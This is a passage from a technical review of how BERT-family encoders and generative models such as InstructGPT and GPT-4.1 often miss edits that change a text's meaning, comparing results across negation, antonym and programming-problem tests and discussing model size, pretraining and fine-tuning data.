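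None of these negation tests came from the same source as the training data. This matters because a model can do well on a test that shares a source with its training data but badly on others, as NegMPNet did. NegMPNet is MPNet fine-tuned on other collections of negated sentences, including the training part of a dataset called Cannot. It scored 69.4 on Cannot's own test, compared with 34.9 for MPNet and 55.7 for HedgeMPNet. But on queries that exclude something, such as a request for an actor's films other than a named one, it scored 46.8%, below MPNet's 69.3%, HedgeMPNet's 73.1% and the chance level of 50%.

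HedgeMPNet's gains came with much worse search performance, where its score dropped from 43.1 to 35.8. Its average over 56 general datasets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1 because better classification partly offset this loss. Search depends on recognising that texts are about the same topic, and a sentence and its negation share a topic. Pushing their vectors apart therefore helps a model distinguish them but probably makes it worse at finding everything on a subject. Using more of the new training data strengthened both effects.

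Truong and colleagues found that including hedged sentences in training limited the drop in general performance. On a smaller set of 16 general datasets, MPNet averaged 60.7. Training on negations alone lowered this to 56.3, while training on both negations and hedged sentences lowered it to 57.3. But treating hedged sentences as close matches could cause errors in natural language inference, where adding "may" to a premise can change the correct label from contradiction to neutral. The researchers did not fine-tune HedgeMPNet as an inference or paraphrase classifier, so it is unknown whether its new vectors would help with the antonyms that BERT misses in those tasks.

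## Do larger or differently pretrained models fail less?

RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT and usually scores higher, reduces undersensitivity much more on some tests than on others. It failed far less often than BERT on altered SQuAD 2.0 questions, but almost as often on antonyms in inference pairs.

### RoBERTa and BERT on the same searches

Welbl and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD 2.0 and ran their largest name-swap search on each. The search succeeded on 54.7% of questions for BERT and 34.5% for RoBERTa. It also succeeded for BERT on 90.7% of the questions where it succeeded for RoBERTa. But only 17.5% of the specific altered questions that made RoBERTa fail also made BERT fail.

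If both searches covered the same 1,000 questions, BERT would fail on 547 and RoBERTa on 345. Both would fail on about 313 of them, only BERT on another 234, and only RoBERTa on another 32. Unrelated failures would overlap on only about 189 questions. RoBERTa therefore seems to avoid some of BERT's failures while adding few of its own.

The 17.5% is much lower than the 90.7% because BERT was tested on only one altered version of each question. In the full search, it could face up to 7,680 versions, and failing on any one of them counted as a failure. If each version had a 17.5% chance of making BERT fail, independently of the others, 12 versions would be enough to find a failure about 90% of the time. The two models thus tend to fail on the same questions, but usually with different replacement names. The 17.5% may also understate how often BERT missed an edit, because the search doesn't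 count cases where BERT repeated its answer with a slightly lower probability.

The 20-point gap between the models may not be entirely due to RoBERTa being more sensitive to changes in the question. If a model already gives its original answer a high probability, the search has less room to raise it. Each rate also leaves out the questions for which that model originally predicted "no answer", so the two rates cover somewhat different questions. The models may also differ in size, because Welbl and colleagues specify the large version of BERT but don't say which version of RoBERTa they used.

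RoBERTa's advantage is much smaller in the antonym search on MNLI by Chen and colleagues. RoBERTa's accuracy is 87.7% and BERT's is 84.0%, so RoBERTa makes 23% fewer ordinary errors. But the search succeeded on 55.9% of RoBERTa's eligible pairs and 57.5% of BERT's, a reduction of only 3%. These rates are averages over three training runs with standard deviations below half a point, so the small difference is probably real.

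Faulty labels can't explain why the gap between BERT and RoBERTa is so small. The earlier rough correction for them lowers BERT's failure rate to about 46% and would lower RoBERTa's to about 44%.

The fine-tuning data might explain this. SQuAD 2.0 has thousands of questions that one wrong detail makes unanswerable, so a better pretrained model has relevant examples to learn from. MNLI has only 261 training pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it. However, RoBERTa did far better than BERT on CheckList sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", although both were fine-tuned on the same ordinary film reviews. Pretraining can therefore make a large difference without special fine-tuning examples, at least for some kinds of edit.

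None of these comparisons isolates the amount of pretraining data, because RoBERTa's pretraining differed from BERT's in several other ways too.

### Larger versions of the same encoder

Comparing two sizes of the same model comes closer to isolating the effect of size. Gui and colleagues did this with TextFlint's antonym edits. The table gives accuracy on 255 MNLI pairs before and after the edits. "Smaller" means the base version, and "larger" means the large version, or xxlarge for ALBERT.

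| Model | Originals, smaller | Originals, larger | Edited, smaller | Edited, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.1% | 87.8% | 55.7% | 61.2% |
| RoBERTa | 87.5% | 92.2% | 63.5% | 74.9% |
| XLNet | 87.5% | 89.4% | 71.0% | 75.7% |
| ALBERT | 87.5% | 91.8% | 50.2% | 69.8% |

In all four families, the larger model got more of the edited pairs right than the smaller one, by 50 pairs for ALBERT, 29 for RoBERTa, 14 for BERT and 12 for XLNet. The gains for BERT and XLNet are small enough that each, taken alone, could be due to chance. RoBERTa-large still got 25% of the edited pairs wrong, compared with 8% of the original pairs.

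Pretraining also mattered. The base versions of RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT had the same accuracy on the original pairs, but their scores on the edited pairs ranged from 50.2% to 71.0%. XLNet-base also beat BERT-large by almost ten points on the edited pairs.

Parameter count does not reliably predict how often models from different families fail. ALBERT-xxlarge has about 235 million parameters, fewer than BERT-large's 340 million, but it scored 8.6 points higher on the edited pairs. ALBERT uses the same parameters in every layer, so its parameter count understates how much computation it does.

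Larger models had a smaller advantage when Gui and colleagues replaced numbers than when they used antonyms. The larger versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet scored between 2.6 and 5.0 points higher than the smaller versions, while the larger ALBERT scored lower than the smaller one, at 46.8% compared with 49.4%. All eight models scored between 46% and 55% on the edited examples, compared with at least 83% on the originals.

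For question answering, Chaturvedi and colleagues tested both sizes of three encoders on stories rewritten to reverse a yes/no answer. For the questions each model originally answered correctly, the table gives the share it got wrong after the rewriting, which is in effect its unchanged-prediction rate.

| Model | CoQA, base | CoQA, large | HotpotQA, base | HotpotQA, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
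| BERT | 47% | 39% | 87% | 86% |
| RoBERTa | 42% | 29% | 85% | 42% |
| XLNet | 39% | 34% | 90% | 60% |

RoBERTa-large failed half as often as RoBERTa-base on HotpotQA, whereas BERT-large did hardly better than BERT-base. RoBERTa-large evidently compared the two people or things in many questions that RoBERTa-base had answered without comparing them. RoBERTa-base did slightly worse than BERT-large on CoQA and about the same on HotpotQA, so its different pretraining gave it no clear advantage over the larger model.

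### Differences before fine-tuning

Testing models before fine-tuning can show what they learned from pretraining alone. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) uses pairs of two-sentence texts that differ only in whether a verb is negated. The first sentence makes the verb more or less likely to appear again in the second. BERT-base generally failed to account for the negation. BERT-large seemed slightly better, but control tests showed its limitations. Only RoBERTa-large behaved broadly as expected.

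RoBERTa-large also did well in a wider comparison, *Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), where it was usually among the best of 29 pretrained models across the tasks. The models had to choose the missing word in sentences such as "It was [blank] a fracture, it was really a break", where the choices were "not" and "really". BART-large has a similar number of parameters and the same pretraining text but did not do as well, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. BART has a different design, with a second part that generates text, and it learned from different exercises.

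Size had little effect on the example with the missing "not". Four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, scored between 53% and 61%, where guessing would score 50%. But a model may fail this kind of test because the format is unfamiliar, and it might respond to negation after fine-tuning.

### DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT

More recent encoders differ from BERT in ways that could affect undersensitivity. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) describes two such encoders. DeBERTa-v3 learned to detect words that another network had replaced, instead of predicting hidden ones. ModernBERT trained on 2 trillion word pieces and can read 8,192 at a time.

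DeBERTa-v3 was pretrained to spot replaced words, which could help it distinguish between words that fit the same sentence. But a model can learn that "sameness" is an unlikely word in a question without learning that it reverses the question's meaning. ELECTRA, which was pretrained on the same kind of task, kept its prediction after an antonym swap on 50.1% of SST-2 sentences in the GradObstinate experiment. The experiment did not include BERT on that dataset, so it doesn't show whether this pretraining helped.

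Most existing comparisons don't measure whether larger or differently pretrained models miss fewer changes of meaning. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) examines how architecture and data affect the general performance of these encoders. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* tested the older DeBERTa-large and other encoders on real Wikipedia edits, and no model's F1 score fell by more than 3.1%, but those edits rarely changed the fact needed for the answer.

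Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, tested the original DeBERTa on SQuAD 1.1 passages with distracting text added. Its F1 score fell from 93.7 to 46.4, while BERT's fell from 87.1 to 32.5. The added text doesn't change the correct answer, so the result is weak evidence about missed changes of meaning. None of these studies reports how often DeBERTa-v3 or ModernBERT keeps its prediction after a label-changing edit.

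### InstructGPT and its predecessors

Generative models such as GPT-3 write an answer word by word instead of choosing a label or marking a span. Early results suggested that making them larger could make them miss more changes of meaning. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) tested GPT-3 and OPT models of several sizes with negated prompts, which asked for the opposite of the usual answer. Larger models did better on ordinary prompts but worse on negated ones. The paper suggests that larger models are better at continuing familiar text, and that this makes a single "not" less likely to change their answer.

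*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) describes later work in which training models to follow instructions reduced this effect. It also cites a finding that ChatGPT handled negation and antonyms much better than earlier models. The trend with size in GPT-3 and OPT therefore does not hold for all large models.

Chaturvedi and colleagues gave their edited stories to two versions of InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following models from before ChatGPT. After the researchers reversed the answer, text-davinci-002 lost 39% of its correct answers on CoQA and 60% on HotpotQA. The later text-davinci-003 lost 40% and 43%. On CoQA, text-davinci-003 and RoBERTa-large both got 94.2% of the original questions right, but RoBERTa-large lost only 29% of its correct answers after the edits.

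The InstructGPT models could handle simpler texts. On one-sentence stories about coloured objects, text-davinci-002 answered 96.7% of 1,040 questions correctly, and text-davinci-003 missed only 14, where it replied "not necessarily" instead of "no". Their errors on the rewritten stories therefore probably came from harder inferences, such as working out that a wife who tormented a boy did not console him.

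After the sentence supporting the answer was deleted and the answer alone was put back, the two models' outputs still matched the original answer as follows.

| Model | CoQA, exact match | CoQA, F1 | HotpotQA, exact match | HotpotQA, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 46.4% | 58.5 | 14.1% | 32.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 28.0% | 45.6 | 25.6% | 41.7 |

The newer model, text-davinci-003, did better than text-davinci-002 on CoQA but worse on HotpotQA. According to OpenAI's documentation, the two were similar except that text-davinci-003 was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, while text-davinci-002 had only supervised training. The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the training method, and it shows no consistent benefit from reinforcement learning.

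Comparing either model with BERT can't isolate the effect of any one factor, because the models differ in size, pretraining data, fine-tuning and output format. The GradObstinate paper's few examples with GPT-3 and ChatGPT are even weaker evidence, because they are individual cases with strange replacement words and can't show how often these models miss a change of meaning.

### Generative models in 2025 and 2026

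More recent generative models still miss some edits that change the correct answer. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 50 LeetCode programming problems. They had Claude Sonnet 4 change a decisive word in each problem, such as "max" to "min", and repeated this up to ten times per problem. They then ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problem, where a pass meant that the program solved the original problem instead of the edited one.

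About 46% of the programs still passed. The models had failed 8% to 15% of the problems before any edits, so they kept the old solution for roughly 50% to 54% of those they could originally solve. Programs passed less often as changes accumulated, and most models' pass rates were below 30% after ten changes, so the rate after a single change must have been higher than the average.

These figures have two weaknesses. Ismailov and Asanova did not write tests for the new problems, so a program that failed the old tests may have been wrong for the new problems too. They also don't report any human check that each edit changed which programs were correct.

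The prompt often kept the original function name, which still described the old task. When the researchers replaced it with the neutral name "solved", the median pass rate fell from 46% to 34%, although their step-by-step results show a smaller difference of 3 to 6 points. The old name seems to have affected the models much as old opinion words do when left in an edited film review. The models may also have been trained on these well-known problems and reproduced a familiar solution.

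Extra reasoning didn't help. The three models that reason before answering kept the old solution 1.6 points more often than the three that don't, a difference small enough to be chance. Only Claude Sonnet 4 was tested both with and without extended thinking. The other comparisons are between different models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

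In 2026, Yoon and colleagues found that the models they tested repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases when a question was negated. They traced the models' handling of negation to particular attention heads and neurons. These make the original answer less likely and promote another favoured answer of the same type, such as "Paris" instead of "Madrid" when the question asks what is not the capital of Spain. The models fail when this shift is too small to overcome their preference for the original answer.

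*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) supports this account. The paper compares the scores a model gives to two possible next words, one correct for the ordinary prompt and the other for the negated prompt. Most models were almost perfect on ordinary prompts and much worse on negated ones. But negation did change their scores, even when the change was too small to make the correct word score higher.

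Yoon and colleagues also tried a training method that requires a larger shift when the model was more confident in its original answer. It reduced failures on negated questions and harmed the models' general abilities less than standard fine-tuning did.

Current models do much better when the edited text clearly supports the new answer. For example, the four models Wang and Song tested made few mistakes on film reviews that people had rewritten to reverse their sentiment. Failure rates were much higher in the negation and programming tests, possibly because the models had a strong memory of the old answer, but none of these studies compared the three kinds of test on the same models.

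### Fine-tuning data and output format

Changing the fine-tuning data can help more than changing the pretrained model. In the largest search by Welbl and colleagues, adding questions with randomly replaced names to BERT-large's training data lowered its failure rate to 18.9%, compared with 34.5% for RoBERTa. BERT-large's network, pretraining and possible outputs stayed the same, so the improvement came from the fine-tuning data. The comparison with RoBERTa favours the retrained BERT, though, because the added questions contained the same kind of edit as the test.

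The effect of output format is harder to isolate, because SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0 models differ in both their possible outputs and their training questions. The CoQA experiments separate these factors better, because every encoder could answer "unknown" from the start. When the evidence was deleted and the bare answer added back, BERT-large answered "unknown" 4% of the time and RoBERTa-large 22%. After training on such examples, the rates rose to 94% and 95%. This suggests that the models needed examples of when to answer "unknown" as well as the ability to do so.

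With generative models, the output format can also distort the measurement. Chaturvedi and colleagues' exact-match scores don't count answers that repeat the old one in slightly different words, which is probably why the F1 scores are so much higher. Chen, Ye and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often called IMDb reviews "neutral", although the only permitted labels were positive and negative. If a model called a review positive and then called its reversed version neutral, the second answer would count as an error but not as an unchanged prediction. Researchers could isolate the effect of format by giving one model the same edited texts twice, asking first for a fixed label and then for a free answer.
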